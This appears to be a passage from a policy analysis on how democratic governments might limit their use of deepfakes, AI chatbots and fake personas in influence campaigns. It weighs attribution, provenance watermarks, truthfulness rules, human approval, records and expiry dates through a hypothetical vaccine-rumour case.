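| Goal | Is it meant to stop immediate harm, to retaliate or to educate? |
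| Traceability | Could anyone trace it to the government, and what would happen then? |

One study's general advice is that governments should not use deepfakes, because discovery would probably damage their credibility. For the study, six senior figures from defence, intelligence, law, technology and research discussed five hypothetical scenarios. All six opposed a government using deepfakes on its own population, but five liked the idea of a drug company planting fake designs on its own computers, where only a thief would act on them.

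The interviewees largely accepted three exceptions: an immediate threat, retaliation for a rival's deepfake, and teaching the public how convincing fakes can be. One interviewee thought a government could answer a hostile deepfake by flooding the internet with its own, although Byman and colleagues warn that this might harm billions of ordinary users. A later article, *Should Democratic Governments Use Deepfakes?* (Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian, 2024), describes a milder form of retaliation, in which the government clearly labels its fakes and uses them to educate people. The article still allows for deceiving a single leader in a grave emergency, for example by planting a video before an invasion in which a Russian general sounds disloyal to Vladimir Putin.

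Some interviewees would also accept a fake image of a real atrocity that nobody could safely film, such as a burial pit. But the government might get the details wrong, and if the fake were exposed, people could conclude that the real pits don't exist. A labelled reconstruction would carry much less risk.

Traceability is the least satisfactory factor. A cautious official should consider it, but it makes a deepfake easier to approve when the government can better hide its involvement, and the people deceived are no better off. Byman and colleagues do expect most deepfakes to be exposed eventually, though, by fact-checkers, better detection software or officials who boast about them.

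They propose a "deepfake equities commission" to apply the factors. An earlier paper, *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023), had suggested a similar process modelled on one in cybersecurity. A senior director of the National Security Council would chair the commission. The Departments of Defense, Justice, State and the Treasury and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence would each send a representative, and someone from civil society with a security clearance would speak for the public. The president would have to approve any use, at least at first, but could delegate that power during a war.

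The proposed commission on deepfakes would make officials consider effects outside their own agency's mission. But the public's representative would be outnumbered, would have no veto, and could not tell the public what the commission was considering. The commission also might not review slanted articles or fake accounts, which governments have used far more than deepfakes.

### Visible attribution

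A rule requiring the government to put its name on every message would stop it from posing as a neighbour or an independent newspaper. Military doctrine has usually been less strict. *AJP-3.10.1* (2015), the UK government's edition of NATO's manual on psychological operations, distinguished "white" products, which acknowledge their sponsor, from "grey" ones, which don't reveal it, and "black" ones, which seem to come from someone else. It described British operations as "predominantly, but not exclusively" white, and noted that black campaigns had generally been less successful.

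NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Psychological Operations (AJP-3.10.1)* required products to be "generally attributable" to NATO or a partner. That wording allows a message whose origin an investigator could establish but an ordinary reader would not notice. The doctrine is no longer in force, according to the UK government's page on it.

An office can evade an attribution rule by putting its name only on an "About" page, or by paying an influencer who doesn't mention the payment. Even an honest label can disappear when someone crops a picture or a chatbot summarises an article. Putting the name in the headline, the spoken script or the picture itself would be safer. This takes almost no time, but the message may lose some of its effect on people who distrust the sender.

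### Provenance marks and watermarks

A visible label depends on the sender's honesty, so some proposals add marks that software can read. *Artificial Intelligence, Deepfakes, and Disinformation* (Helmus, 2022) mentions the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which sets a standard for recording where a file came from. A camera or image generator attaches a record of how it made the file and cryptographically signs that record. If someone alters the file without updating the record, the signature no longer matches.

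The record is attached to the picture as metadata, so it is easy to lose. A screenshot doesn't copy it, and many platforms remove it when they compress an upload. A missing record therefore proves nothing about where a picture came from. A valid signature shows who signed the file, but the contents may still be false.

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself. In an image, it consists of tiny changes that people can't see. In text, it can be in the choice of words. Before each word, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves, and the model slightly favours one half. Someone with the key can then check for the watermark by counting the favoured words. Ordinary text of 200 words would contain about 100 of them. If the model chose favoured words 70 per cent of the time, the text would contain about 140, which is far too many to be chance.

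If an editor then replaced three quarters of the words, the count would fall to about 110, which ordinary text could easily reach. Translation changes every word and usually removes the pattern. A 20-word post is too short to provide much evidence even if nobody edits it. Heavy compression, cropping or re-recording can weaken marks in images and sound. Anyone running a downloaded model can also switch off the watermarking.

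According to *Synthetic Media & Deepfakes*, from the news and technology research centre CNTI, detection and provenance tools are unlikely to prevent all the harm from altered content. The Forum on Information and Democracy (2026) says that detecting and attributing fakes is still slower and more costly than making them. Provenance marks are most useful to a government that wants to prove a video is its own, and they do little to restrain a government that wants to hide its role.

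### A truthfulness standard

The NATO manual required psychological operations to be based on true information, because a lie that works today makes later true messages less believable. Brandt (2021) similarly argues in *How Democracies Can Win an Information Contest Without Undercutting Their Values* that democracies should not covertly spread false or misleading information. She recommends that they use accurate material to expose corruption and repression in rival states.

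France has a rule of this kind and openly debates its drawbacks. In *Convaincre pour vaincre*, Bansept (2026) describes truthfulness as a norm that separates France from its adversaries, provided the country accepts the tactical disadvantage. Bansept, a colonel who took command of the French military's influence centre this year, also quotes General Thierry Burkhard, a former chief of the defence staff, who wrote that the truth of a message matters less than its manner and tempo. Burkhard still saw transparency as a long-term source of strength, but an officer in a hurry could easily take the remark as permission to be less careful about the truth.

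A ban on falsehood doesn't stop an office from choosing only the facts that suit it, or from attributing true statements to an invented speaker. Bansept himself wants the military to have channels without official markings for producing and distributing content. The ban also needs an exception for deceiving enemy forces. The Ministère des Armées' *Éléments publics de doctrine militaire de lutte informatique d’influence (L2I)*, the public version of France's doctrine on online influence, allows ruses to discredit a hostile information attack. Civilians would also see such a ruse if it were used on social media.

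A stronger standard would require an evidence file for every factual claim and a quick correction of any claim that turns out to be wrong. But checking takes time, and when the facts aren't known yet, admitting that is less persuasive than a confident rumour.

### Banning invented and impersonated people

Brandt would also ban fictitious personas. Her main example is a French operation, begun in 2018, that used fake accounts to pose as locals in several African countries and argue with Russian fake accounts. Facebook exposed both sides in late 2020. Nathaniel Gleicher, then its head of cybersecurity policy, said that when both sides use the same methods "they end up looking sort of the same". People in those countries who wanted to discuss their own politics had to do so among two groups of foreigners posing as locals.

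Britain's Government Communications, which sets standards for official publicity, requires staff to get a person's written consent before copying their likeness with AI, and to make a record of that consent available to the public. The policy, updated in August 2025, would rule out a faked confession or an AI clone of a foreign president, but would allow an ambassador to have her own speech dubbed.

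A ban on fake personas is clearer than a ban on "misleading" content, but a government office could still pay real people to recite its script, or invent an institute instead of a person. A ban on deepfakes of real people would not cover images of an invented massacre. The rules also need to cover fake organisations and events.

Under these bans, a government would lose access to closed forums where nobody would talk to an official. It could still let investigators read those forums under false names, as long as they didn't post propaganda there. If the bans also covered combat, an army would lose some ruses that the law of war permits, so a narrow exception for deceiving enemy forces would be reasonable.

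### Human approval

Almost every official policy promises human oversight, but that can mean very different things. Under the British policy, people review press releases, posters and other fixed content before publication. For chatbots and for advertisements that AI generates on the spot, people oversee the design and testing before launch, but nobody has to read what a chatbot tells a particular person.

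Having officials read every reply would take a lot of staff time. If a chatbot held 10,000 conversations with ten replies each, and an official spent a minute on every reply, this would take about 1,670 hours, or roughly 42 working weeks. Reviewing faster makes approval a formality, because an officer who clears 400 posts an hour has nine seconds for each.

Approving only the campaign is much faster, and real-time agents like those in the plans Biddle reported would need it. But the officer can't know what an agent will say to someone who asks an unexpected question. As a compromise, experts could approve a set of answers, and the chatbot could choose among them or pass the question to a person. The chatbot would sound more repetitive but make fewer mistakes.

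Requiring human approval guards against errors better than it guards against bad intentions. The NATO manual called for commanders to delegate approval to the lowest appropriate level so that units could respond quickly. The people approving a message may then be the ones most eager to send it. People were heavily involved in the U.S. military's anti-vaccine campaign in the Philippines, and that did not prevent it.

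### Keeping messages away from citizens

France limits its online influence operations to military operations outside its territory, and each one needs its own rules of engagement. RAND notes that the Pentagon's principal adviser on information operations is responsible for reducing Americans' exposure to them.

Geographic limits make it harder for a government to campaign openly against its critics at home, but forwarding, search engines and chatbots carry material across borders. A strict limit would also stop emigrants from reading useful information, and it would not protect foreigners whom the government deceives. The French doctrine goes a little further by ruling out attempts to influence foreign elections, which gives foreign voters some protection but would not protect a foreign patient deciding about a vaccine.

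### Records, evaluation and expiry dates

Auditors will need to know what the government published and who approved it. Under the British Government Communication Service's *Framework for Ethical Innovation* (2024), staff should be able to explain to ministers how they reached a decision. Records of AI work should include the instructions, the model version, the output, any edits, and where the message appeared.

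An office required to log its use of AI can still avoid leaving a useful record by giving the work to a contractor or classifying the file. RAND warns that the Pentagon's more flexible contracts, which are exempt from some reporting rules, can reduce transparency. Logging takes little time, but records of private chatbot conversations could endanger the people in them, so auditors shouldn't need their names.

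Reports to legislators give some of this information to people who can cut the budget. American intelligence agencies already report covert action to congressional committees. In France, members of the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, have evaluated the state's influence work abroad and its defences at home. But Bansept notes that the government never published the national influence strategy it had promised, which makes its performance harder to judge. Officials can also overwhelm legislators with counts of posts and views, and secrecy may prevent legislators from telling anyone about their concerns.

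An independent evaluation needs measurements from before the campaign, as the NATO manual recognised, and a stopping rule that officials can't change when the results disappoint them. In medical trials, independent monitors can recommend stopping early if the trial is doing harm. Similarly, a health campaign might stop if belief in the rumour rose among people who saw its messages, compared with similar people who didn't. Such an evaluation takes money and time, and some people would receive the message later than others. An office could still choose an easy target or a friendly evaluator. RAND found that the Pentagon lacked standard criteria even for assessing generative AI tools.

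An expiry date ends a programme unless someone renews it. Congress let the Global Engagement Center's mandate lapse, but a successor office operated for several more months. The dispute over the mandate had been about Americans' speech, not measured results abroad. An expiry date forces a decision but can't ensure that it is well informed, and a useful programme may lose staff while it waits.

### A rumour about a donated vaccine

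Imagine that a democracy donates a vaccine to another country, and a popular video there falsely claims that it causes infertility. Officials propose five responses:

- a labelled translation of the trial data
- a chatbot that identifies itself as AI and as the donor government's
- a health website that names the government only on its "About" page
- accounts that pose as local mothers and nurses
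- a deepfake in which the rumour's author confesses to inventing it

| Proposal | Visible attribution | Truthfulness | No false identities | A person approves each message | No exposure at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled translation | Passes | Passes if it explains the data's limits | Passes | Passes | Cannot guarantee |
| Disclosed chatbot | Passes | Passes if it keeps to checked answers | Passes | Fails if it writes its own replies | Cannot guarantee |
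| Lightly attributed site | Fails | Can pass | Passes if its writers are real | Passes | Cannot guarantee |
| Local-seeming personas | Fails | Medical claims can pass; the speakers are false | Fails | Can pass | Cannot guarantee |
| Faked confession | Fails | Fails | Fails | Can pass | Cannot guarantee |

If the trial recorded pregnancies but wasn't designed to study fertility, the translation must include that fact, even though this will make it sound less certain than the rumour. A doctor who speaks the language should check the translation. The chatbot can then use the same evidence to answer follow-up questions.

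If only the accuracy of the medical information matters, the website is acceptable, and perhaps so is a persona who posts the same facts. People who think readers are entitled to know the source will reject both. But requiring only that the source be disclosed isn't enough either, because that would permit lies told under the source's real name.

Someone who judges only by consequences might choose the personas if children were dying and parents distrusted the donor government. That person would have to show that an honest local messenger couldn't persuade the parents, and count the damage to later vaccination campaigns if the deception were exposed. Byman and colleagues similarly argue that a leaked deepfake about an unrelated subject could weaken a government's appeals for vaccination.

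The fake confession does badly on the CSIS factors. The man whose voice it fakes could deny it within hours, the audience would be large, and a mob might attack him. Stopping a deadly outbreak is a serious goal, but honest alternatives exist. If he had privately admitted making up the rumour, one of the CSIS interviewees might defend the fake as "based on the truth". But even then, the government could publish its evidence or a clearly labelled re-enactment instead of forging his voice.

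All five proposals could satisfy the rules on records, legislative reports, evaluation and expiry. An official could approve the fake confession, log it, report it to a committee, measure its effect and stop using it after 90 days. These rules help people find mistakes and assign responsibility, but they don't forbid anything unless the law also limits the content.

### What if the government doesn't want limits?

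Voluntary rules are the easiest to escape, since a British minister can change the AI policy and a French defence chief can revise the doctrine. A president who wanted a deepfake could appoint a sympathetic chair to the proposed commission and then approve its recommendation. Labels and watermarks would fail too, because the office with a reason to hide would decide whether to use them.

A statute is harder to change, but someone still has to discover violations and have the power to act on them. Internal watchdogs are vulnerable. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general at once. Legislators from the president's party may not want to investigate. Germany's constitution partly addresses this by letting a quarter of the members of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, force a committee of inquiry even if the governing majority objects.

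Limits on money and time hold up better because the government needs somebody else's agreement to continue a programme. An expired programme needs a new vote, and breaking a spending ban leaves contracts and invoices for auditors to find. Neither limit is much use when the same party controls the government and the legislature, or when officials hide the work inside a larger secret budget.

Outsiders can sometimes act without the government's consent. Platforms can remove fake accounts, researchers can trace advertisements, and reporters can protect sources who reveal a campaign. AI will make the fake accounts harder to recognise, so payments and internal records will matter more as evidence. A law could require agencies to send copies of those records to an independent auditor before an official has any reason to delete them.
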